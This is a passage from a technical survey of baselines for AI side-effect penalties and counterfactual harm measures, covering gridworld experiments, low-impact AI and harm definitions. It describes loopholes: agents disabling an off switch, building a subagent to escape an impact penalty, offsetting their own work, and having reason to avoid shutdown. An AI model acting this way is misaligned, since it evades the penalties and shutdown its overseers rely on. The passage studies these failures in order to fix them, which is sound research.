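Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β is the weight on that distance. Designers add this penalty to change the ranking of policies, which potential-based shaping leaves unchanged. A suitable β makes the penalty for breaking a vase larger than the value of the few seconds saved by walking into it, while keeping the penalty for breaking eggs no larger than the reward for making an omelette.

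### Baselines and deviation measures

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction since the start is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken the no-op at every step.
- Stepwise inaction is the state the world would now be in if the agent had behaved as it did until the last step, and then taken the no-op instead of its last action.

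They combine these with three deviation measures. Two of the measures use reachability, R(x; y), which describes how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the quickest route takes N steps, R(x; y) is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ = 1, reachability is 1 for any state the agent can eventually reach and 0 for any other.

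- Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting from the actual state s to the baseline state s′.
- Relative reachability is the average, over all states x, of max{R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0}. It measures how many options the agent has lost compared with the baseline.
- Attainable utility is the average of |V(s′) − V(s)| over a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand in for other goals someone might have. V(s) is the highest return the agent could get from state s under one of those rewards.

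Unreachability gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because either way the agent can't get back to the baseline. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for a hundred, because more arrangements of the room become impossible.

As defined here, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts both losses and gains. Krakovna and colleagues also tried a version of relative reachability that counts both and a version of attainable utility that counts only losses. They call measures that count only losses "truncated" and measures that count both "absolute".

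### A diner's sushi and a rescued vase

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to walk to a goal square. It can get there equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way, and it should leave the dish alone.

If we ignore the agent's own position, we can suppose that the sushi is on the belt, off the belt or eaten. The agent can bring about all three conditions until someone eats the sushi, after which only the last remains possible. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives these penalties at the end.

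| What happened | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline, truncated | Inaction baseline, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diner ate the sushi | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent took it off the belt | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalized when the diner eats the sushi, and it can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because the diner would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

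In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. Here the inaction baseline causes the problem, because the vase breaks in the baseline and a safe vase therefore counts as a deviation at every later step. With the absolute measure and β = 3, the penalty for each such step is 3 × 2/3 = 2. If 15 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase safe ends with 50 − 30 = 20. An agent that collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks after three steps, ends with 50 − 6 = 44. Undoing one's own work in this way is called offsetting.

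The truncated measure with γ = 1 gives the agent no reason to offset, since rescuing the vase only adds options. With γ below 1, rescuing the vase also makes one option slightly worse, because a broken vase is now a few steps away instead of already there. The resulting small penalty is enough to make the agent put the vase back.

Stepwise inaction avoids both failures. The agent receives at most one penalty for the rescue, at the same time as the reward. If it then stands still, the actual and baseline states are identical, so it receives no further penalty.

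### Testing the combinations

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds with every combination of baseline and measure. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. They averaged the scores over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 is the intended behaviour and 0 is the unsafe behaviour.

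Two further worlds test other failures. In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer path pushes it to the right. Even the push to the right is technically irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. In the off-switch world, a switch ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal unless the agent disables it.

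| World | Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Takes the food | Safe | Safe |
| Vase | Relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
| Vase | Relative reachability, γ = 1, truncated | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Box | Unreachability | Corners the box | Corners the box | Corners the box |
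| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Off switch | Relative reachability, attainable utility, truncated | Safe | Disables the switch | Not run |
| Off switch | Relative reachability, attainable utility, absolute | Safe | Safe | Not run |

Agents that took the food, put the vase back or cornered the box scored 0. Without any penalty, agents scored 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the vase world and 0 in the box world. A badly chosen penalty was therefore much worse than none in the sushi and vase worlds.

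Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can never return to the starting state in that world, so the penalty is always 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains that this acts as a constant penalty on each move and gives the agent no reason to touch the food. In the vase world, the agent using attainable utility with truncation and the inaction baseline offset in some runs but not in others. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to training that had not converged.

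In the box world, the result depends on the deviation measure and not on the baseline. Unreachability gives the maximum penalty for either push, so the agent takes the shorter path. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because that makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable.

The off-switch results depend on both the baseline and the measure. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that disables the switch probably has more options than if it had done nothing, and a truncated measure doesn't penalize extra options. An absolute measure does, but it also discourages improvements that people want. This result also depends on how the simulation represents shutdown. It did not hold in another test world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

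Krakovna and colleagues built these worlds to provoke particular failures, and they tuned β on a score that a real designer could not see. Failing in these worlds is therefore stronger evidence against a penalty than passing is in its favor. They describe avoiding these failures as a bare minimum.

### Never switched on, or idle for a step

The no-op in the experiments is assumed to have the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. An earlier proposal, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), instead compares the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on.

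To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the AI starts only if a signal X passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty is the difference between what one would predict given X and what one would predict given a blocked signal, ¬X. One version describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all of them, the penalty is

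R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all combinations. These are ordinary conditional probabilities, not interventions. But the gas fails at random, so learning that it failed reveals little about anything else, and conditioning on the failure comes close to intervening.

The gas doesn't determine what people would do next. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI failed to start, its builders would probably try again, and the baseline world would then contain the AI. As with Billy and his rock, someone has to decide whether the baseline includes the builders' response. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that other techniques could deal with this, but don't work out the details.

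The baselines "never switched on" and "idle at every step" can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a robot stands motionless in a shop all night and its presence scares off a burglar. It has had no effect compared with a robot that idles at every step, but it has prevented a burglary compared with a shop that has no robot. Armstrong and Levinstein would put the AI in a sealed box so that nobody can tell whether it is running. Any remaining difference between the world where it is on and the world where it is off would then come from its decisions.

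Both baselines can overstate an AI's impact when small causes have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The world is now very different from how it would have been without the AI, but nobody would call serving apricots a high-impact act. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes, rather than the outcomes themselves, helps because nobody could have predicted which candidate the apricots would favour.

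Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that such measures are enough. If the weather depends on every movement, every movement carries a large penalty. A high β makes the agent do nothing, while a low β lets it act but may also let it do real damage, because the penalty does not distinguish a changed breeze from a hurricane. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they foresee more of the consequences of moving.

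### Effects that arrive later

Stepwise inaction has its own weakness. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. At the next step the vase is still intact, and when it hits the ground, doing nothing in the last step would not have saved it, so the simple stepwise penalty never counts the breakage.

The usual repair is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The penalty compares a rollout from the actual state with a rollout from the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give each state a rollout value for every option x:

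RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ Vₓ(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops starting from s, and Vₓ is the value of the option in that state. The formula is a weighted average of Vₓ over these states. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a belt, where it will break two steps later. With γ = 0.99, the option of having an intact vase has a rollout value of only 0.02 from that state, compared with 1 if the agent had left the vase on a table. The agent therefore incurs the penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

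Rollouts still leave the agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty.

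Comparing with inaction since the start solves this problem. In that baseline the agent never left the house and the vase is still standing, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends inaction since the start, whereas the 2018 paper favoured the stepwise version. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, so a good baseline can't rule out all offsetting. It should encourage the agent to undo the by-products of its work but discourage it from undoing the work itself.

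### Counting the tasks that remain possible

The 2020 paper replaces the penalty with an auxiliary reward for keeping future tasks possible. Each future task asks the agent to reach some goal state. In a deterministic world, the credit for task i is

min{Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)}

where s′ is the state after inaction since the start, and Vᵢ is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach the goal, or zero if the agent can't reach it. Taking the smaller value means that the agent gets no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Once the diner would have eaten the sushi, saving it earns nothing.

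Krakovna and colleagues use this setting to define interference exactly. An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. They prove that their own auxiliary reward creates no such incentive in any deterministic world.

In the puzzle, the agent can collect coins faster by pushing two boxes into positions they can't be recovered from. The method was then compared with a version that has no baseline and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode.

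| Auxiliary reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the baseline well. Adding the baseline stops nearly all interference with the sushi and changes nothing in the worlds where only the agent acts. The network's remaining side effects come from approximation errors, which a better baseline would not fix.

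The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in one run out of ten. The agent shouldn't stop the person in that run, or break the vase in the other nine. A baseline averaged over all ten runs wouldn't distinguish these cases, so the baseline has to keep the chance outcomes of the actual run, as the abduction step does in Pearl's method for computing counterfactuals. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

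If the baseline goes back to inaction since the start, the agent will again put the rescued vase back on the belt. The 2020 paper suggests leaving this problem to the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. In the earlier example, where the penalty for a safe vase was 2 per step, a reward of 3 per step would give the agent reason to leave the vase alone.

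Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh any harm that follows from the finished task. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns rewards as it works. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

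In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) proposes another fix for tasks with few rewards, which is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, "doing nothing" means leaving the vase where it is, so the agent has nothing to offset. The agent on its way to the shop earns no reward until it arrives, so its baseline is still the house with the door closed.

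### When doing nothing means a crash

A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Under stepwise inaction, the crash is the default at every moment. Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018 that an agent driving the car would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it too. They suggest "follow the road" as a better default, but note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

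Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving at the start. An expert could write a safe default policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Another option is to hand control back to a human. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that measures an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to a human, though it is meant to evaluate agents, not penalise them.

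In the comments on Krakovna's post, a reader asked whether the baseline should sometimes describe what ought to happen. The post gives the example of a car travelling at constant speed toward a red light, where doing nothing kills a pedestrian. Krakovna replied that the baseline only describes what happens by default and is meant to filter out events the agent did not cause. Krakovna added that deciding what ought to happen would require human input for each environment. Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility, suggested training a simple policy to represent normal behaviour and using it as the default at each step.

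Krakovna's answer fits the sushi world, where the diner acts independently of the agent. It fits the moving car less well, because the agent accelerated the car and so is partly responsible for the "default". A baseline of inaction since the start handles that case, but only if the agent set the car moving.

### Building a subagent to escape the penalty

Under stepwise inaction, an agent that takes the no-op receives no penalty, because the actual and baseline states are the same. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that an agent can exploit this by building a second agent, or subagent, to pursue the task and then taking the no-op forever. Whatever the subagent does afterwards is also part of the baseline, so only the act of building it can be penalized.

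Attainable utility penalties can also let an agent build a subagent with little or no penalty, because they measure what the first agent could achieve. In Armstrong's example, the task is to press a blue button and an auxiliary goal is to press a red one. The agent builds a subagent that heads for the blue button and does not affect the first agent's ability to press the red one. The first agent's attainable utility stays the same, so it incurs no penalty.

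Krakovna replied that inaction rollouts catch many such cases. If the agent builds a subagent, the rollout simulates the agent doing nothing afterward, so it includes everything the subagent goes on to do. The agent avoids the penalty only if the subagent achieves none of the auxiliary goals, and the designer can choose goals that make this difficult, such as reaching any state other than the one before the agent built the subagent.

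Armstrong answered that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does. The penalty then limits the subagent's actions but no longer its abilities. In his example, the agent may not press the red button or gain the power to teleport, but the subagent may gain that power as long as it doesn't press the button. He also pointed out that building a subagent can be worthwhile even if the agent loses points by doing so, as long as it would lose more with the alternatives. If the agent would lose 1 point per step for 30 steps by doing the job safely, it does better to build a subagent and lose 10 points once.

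Krakovna agreed that the comparison with the alternatives matters, and added a case in which having a subagent would lower the penalty. On the winding road, each turn of the wheel replaces a predicted crash with a safe outcome, so rollouts can penalise the driver repeatedly for staying on the road. A subagent avoids these penalties because its driving is already part of the default. She called this a general fault of rollouts that needs fixing.

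Her reply shows that designers can penalize an agent for building subagents, but not that the penalty will be large enough. Armstrong's argument is strongest against attainable utility with stepwise inaction, one of the combinations that did best in the 2018 experiments. It fails against the penalty on changes to billions of facts about the world if the baseline is a world without the AI, because that penalty covers changes made by any machine and the agent cannot change the baseline.

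### Recent penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility to language-model agents. Weaker models act as overseers and score each action the agent might take. The penalty for action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀(s))|

where qᵢ is overseer i's score and a₀(s) is the baseline action in that state. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. After a harmful action the system raises λ, and after a harmless one it lowers λ, so that the long-run rate of harm approaches a target set in advance.

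This method largely solves the problem of choosing the penalty's weight, at least where someone can observe the harm, but it doesn't solve the problem of the winding road. Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that the baseline action is harmless, because a large enough λ makes the agent take it every time. If doing nothing causes a crash, raising λ causes more crashes. A coding agent halfway through moving a database has a similar problem, since stopping could leave the data split between two systems.

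Text adventure games have no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati use the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. They count only violations beyond that number as harm. The baseline is therefore harmless by definition, even if every available action includes a theft.

They also tried four baselines on coding tasks with a target harm rate of 10%.

| Baseline action | Harm rate |
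|---|---|
| The patch made with the fewest steps | 10.4% |
| The candidate with the lowest penalty | 11.1% |
| The candidate whose worst score is highest | 9.8% |
| The candidate with the highest average score | 10.7% |

The system adjusts λ until the harm rate is near the target, so one would expect similar rates even if the choice of baseline mattered. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agents got equally useful work done. The method compares each action with an alternative at the same step, so if a door is already open, doing nothing leaves it open. Closing the door would then count as a change, and the method might penalize the agent for it.

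A penalty that never applies to inaction can also make inaction too attractive. *RLVP* (2026) describes a training method that penalises violations along the way and rewards the final outcome. Removing the outcome reward and keeping only the penalty reduced success to zero in every run. The paper recommends penalising only what an agent does, never what it fails to do, and keeping the task reward as the main signal. This prevents one kind of paralysis, but it also means that an agent is not penalised for omissions such as leaving a door open.

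Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, show that a side-effect penalty can stop an agent from helping someone who already needs it. In their grid world, a person is trapped in a large vat on the agent's shortest path to its goal. An agent without a penalty smashed the vat to get through, and so rescued the person 98.7% of the time. With a side-effect penalty, it avoided smashing the vat, and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding a separate reward based on the trapped person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%. None of the three standard baselines would help, because in each the vat is intact and the person is still inside. The penalty has to distinguish good changes from bad ones, as Lindner and colleagues had argued.

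Other recent systems for language-model agents penalise a specific harm rather than any departure from a general baseline. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. Penalising favours that hurt that team cut the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the overall rate of favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. This penalty gives agents no reason to interfere with people as in the sushi example, but its designers had to know in advance whom the agents might harm, which general penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

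Most everyday safeguards are simpler still. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and systems that block calls whose effects are hard to reverse. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, uses an explicit baseline, a null action that a contract may specify. Blocking calls by reversibility alone would repeat the fault of the unreachability measure in the box world, since deleting one old log file and deleting a company's records may be equally irreversible. It would also miss harm from inaction, such as when an agent starts an expensive server and never turns it off.

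## Harm measured against a default action

Side-effect penalties compare states of the world without measuring whether anyone is better or worse off, and for this reason one of them stopped an agent from freeing a trapped person. Harm, by contrast, concerns how well a particular person fares. Philosophers most often define it using the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off.

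"Without it" leaves the alternative open, and Richens and colleagues fill the gap with a default action ā. Written out in full, their measure of the harm done by action a, which led to outcome y in circumstances x, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here U is the person's utility, and Y(ā) is the outcome that the default action would have produced. The sum runs over every possible value y* of that outcome, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Because of the max{0, ·}, no comparison counts as both a harm and a benefit.

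Averaging over outcomes before anyone acts gives an action's expected harm and expected benefit. Since max{0, z} − max{0, −z} = z for any number z, it follows that

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of a − expected utility of ā

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to extra harm as long as it brings an equal amount of extra benefit.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

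Suppose a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but Richens and colleagues observe that doctors favour treatment 1, because the patients who die after receiving it would also have died without it.

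In the model, half of patients would recover untreated, 40% resist treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, with each trait independent of the others. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills the 10% of patients (0.2 × 0.5) who are allergic to it and would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

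The model used by Richens and colleagues can also be used to calculate harm with treatment 2 as the default, though they do not work out this case. Treatment 1 fails to save the 20% of patients who resist it and would also die untreated. Of these, 80% are not allergic to treatment 2 and would have survived on it. The expected harm of treatment 1 is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while that of treatment 2 is zero. The same method gives the other values in the table.

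| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Changing the default reverses the ranking of the two treatments. The reversal holds even if resistance and allergy are not independent, though the exact figure of 0.16 depends on their independence. Half of the patients who die from treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, and treatment 1 would have saved all of them. So at most 10% of patients would die whichever treatment they received, and the harm of treatment 1 would still be at least 0.1.

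The default can also decide which treatment an agent chooses. Richens and colleagues propose that agents maximise utility minus λ times harm, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With λ = 1 and no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent chooses treatment 1. If treatment 2 is the default instead, the scores are 0.64 and 0.8, so the agent chooses treatment 2.

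### An investment and a drug dose

Risk aversion requires no default action, but it is not equivalent to avoiding harm measured against one. Richens and colleagues show this with an example in which Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

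An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, multiplies the investment if its aversion is mild and cancels it if its aversion is strong. Whatever its level of risk aversion, it never makes the clever trade, even though that trade always leaves Alice $10 better off. This is because the variance term penalises the trade for market swings that Alice would have faced anyway.

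A harm-averse assistant behaves more sensibly. The trade causes no harm, while multiplying by 20 has an expected harm of about $158. The assistant never cancels, but makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9 and otherwise multiplies by 20.

This good behaviour depends on the default. If Alice had not yet invested, keeping the $80 would be a natural default, and the same formula would give the trade an expected harm of about $27, because the market might leave her with less than $80. The harm-averse assistant would then multiply by 20 for λ below about 10.7 and cancel for any higher value, so it would never make the trade, like the risk-averse assistant.

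Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the average improvement peaks at 19.3 mg. With a zero dose as the baseline, a dose slightly below this peak halves the expected harm and reduces the average improvement by only 0.2%. An even lower dose cuts the harm by 90% and reduces the improvement by 2%. With λ = 100, the best dose is 17.3 mg.

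However, the 90% is a share of a very small expected harm. At 19.3 mg, the model's parameters imply an average improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. The lower dose gives up 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 40. Richens and colleagues defend large values of λ by arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

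For patients who already take 19.3 mg, that dose might be a better default than zero. The usual dose would then have no expected harm, while the dose that cut harm by 90% would have an expected harm of more than 0.4 points, because more than half of the patients would have improved more on their usual dose.

### Why recovery rates are not enough

A hospital that records only treatments and recoveries sees an 80% recovery rate for both treatments. Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Expected utility and the usual rewards in reinforcement learning are factual. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

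Their theorems take the default as fixed.

- Maximising utility minus λ times harm never leads to a strictly harmful action, for any λ above zero.
- If an agent maximises the person's utility alone, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a strictly harmful action counts as optimal.
- The same holds for every other factual objective when there are at least two actions besides the default.

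The last two results assume that outcomes matter enough for the best outcome of one action to be better than the worst outcome of another. This rules out, for example, a patient who would rather die treated than recover untreated.

The two treatments help show why the results hold. Even if treatment 2's recovery rate stays at 80%, its harm depends on who is allergic. Relative to no treatment, the harm is 0 if every allergic patient would have died anyway, and 0.2 if every allergic patient would have recovered. Suppose a third treatment also has a recovery rate of 80%, but its harm is 0.1 in both cases. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so a factual objective ranks treatment 2 and the third treatment the same way in both. Whichever treatment it ranks higher, that choice is strictly harmful in one of the two cases. Retraining doesn't help, because the new data look the same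 as the old data.

In the dose model, a rule that penalises variance selects lower, less harmful doses at first. But if untreated patients' symptoms become much more variable and higher doses reduce that variability, the same rule selects a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the one with the best average effect.

These theorems prove that a damaging change exists, not that it is likely. They also depend on the agent's options. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that always takes the default action, because its harm is zero by definition. If treatment 2 were the default, choosing it would be harmless in both worlds.

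An outside observer who wants to know how much harm an AI expects to cause has a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an AI that maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and assumes that this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where people have observed it. Suppose a decision succeeds with probability p and the baseline decision with probability p₀. The harm that the AI expects from its decision must then lie between max{0, p₀ − p} and min{p₀, 1 − p}. (The paper prints different limits, which apply to the chance that both decisions would succeed. For the two treatments, they would imply a harm of at least 0.3, although only 20% of treated patients die.)

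With no treatment as the baseline, the limits are 0 and 0.2 for both treatments. An AI that prescribes treatment 2 might therefore believe that none of the patients it kills would have lived untreated, or that all of them would have. If the AI instead withholds treatment and the baseline is treatment 2, the limits are 0.3 and 0.5. Because the lower limit is above 0, the AI's behaviour proves that it expects to cause harm relative to that baseline.

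### Failing to help

Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, so on a careless reading of the comparative account, her decision harms him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by treating "no gift" as the default action, so that Alice merely fails to benefit Bob. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and keeping them harms him.

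A rival account reaches similar verdicts without a default action. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, a level of well-being with which they compare the person's actual outcome. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- The action, rather than some alternative action, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

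The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

On this account, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The verdicts differ because the default utility differs, even if the action, the causal structure and the waiter's preferences are the same in both places.

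### When someone else would have done the damage

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If Alice hadn't taken them, Bob would have lost them anyway, so by the simple formula Alice did him no harm. This is a case of preemption, like Suzy breaking the window before Billy can.

Richens and colleagues handle it by measuring harm along only some of the model's causal paths. They remove Alice's theft but keep Eve's actual behavior fixed, so she still does nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, and if having them is worth 1 to him, the theft did a harm of 1. Beckers and colleagues get the same answer from Halpern's earlier definition of causation, which also allows some facts to stay fixed while the action changes.

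Holding the other person fixed isn't always right, though. Richens and colleagues compare two cases.

- Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking the $2 he has.
- Alice shoots a captive from a distance, because she has no other way to save him from being tortured to death.

Suppose the victim's outcome is worth 2 if nobody touches him, 1 after what Alice does, and 0 after what the other person would have done. The equations are the same in both cases. Alice does a harm of 1 if we hold the other person's inaction fixed, but no harm and a benefit of 1 if we let the other person act. Richens and colleagues think that the theft was harmful and that the shooting, in the sense that matters morally, was not. They therefore hold the other thief's inaction fixed but let the torturer act. The default action in both cases is that Alice does nothing, so specifying the default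 action is not enough to determine whether she did harm.

Beckers and colleagues apply their account to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. The driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over, but the cars would collide in 8. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures him. Being unhurt is worth 1 to Bob, the injury from the fence 0.5, and the collision 0.

With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob. If its only alternative was to carry on, which would have been worse, the harm was not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If we accept his claim and count the alert as an alternative, the harm becomes strict.

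Measuring harm against a default action leads to the same dispute. If the default is carrying on, steering into the fence does no harm and brings a benefit of 0.5. If the default is alerting Bob, steering into the fence does a harm of 0.5, provided he is right about his driving. Both accounts show exactly what the disagreement is about, but neither resolves it.

### Objections to each account

Beckers and colleagues object that, on this measure, a default action can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally right action. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, one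 should compare prescribing it with prescribing no drug. This answers the objection, but it also means that the guidelines, an obvious source of defaults, sometimes provide the wrong one.

The other main objection is that choosing the causal paths gives an analyst too much freedom to get the answer they want. Richens and colleagues respond that researchers also have to choose the baseline and the paths when they study treatment effects. That is true, but Beckers and colleagues asked for a principle to guide the choice, and the comparison doesn't supply one.

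Richens and colleagues argue in turn that the rival account implies harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier only if the officer attempts a rescue, and another only if he doesn't. The second sharpshooter therefore kills the soldier, who would have died whatever the officer did. But under the rival account, we can imagine a rescue while holding fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. The soldier survives in that scenario, so the officer counts as having harmed him.

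Their objection to a single default utility is stronger. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility has to be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice's decision to keep her clubs also counts as harm, since giving them to Bob would have prevented the robbery. A default action avoids this problem because Alice and Eve can each have their own default. Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the context, but that doesn't help here because both decisions belong to the same context.

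A default utility can also miss a harm that someone else later repairs. If Alice steals some of Bob's money and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount, Bob ends with what he had at the start. If that is the default, the theft does not count as harm. It would count only if the default were higher, which would mean that Bob should expect more money than he ever had.

In a companion paper, Beckers and colleagues measure how much harm an action causes. Richens and colleagues object that this measure compares each outcome with the best outcome any alternative could have achieved. By this measure, treatment 1 counts as harmful, because some patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. This may be the right standard for a doctor who can tell in advance which patients are allergic, but trials usually measure a drug's harms against a placebo.

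The rival account is also hard to compute, because it requires searching through all the alternatives and all the facts that might be held fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect practical cases to involve few variables, but Richens and colleagues point out that even their simple dose model has infinitely many possible doses.

### Choosing the default

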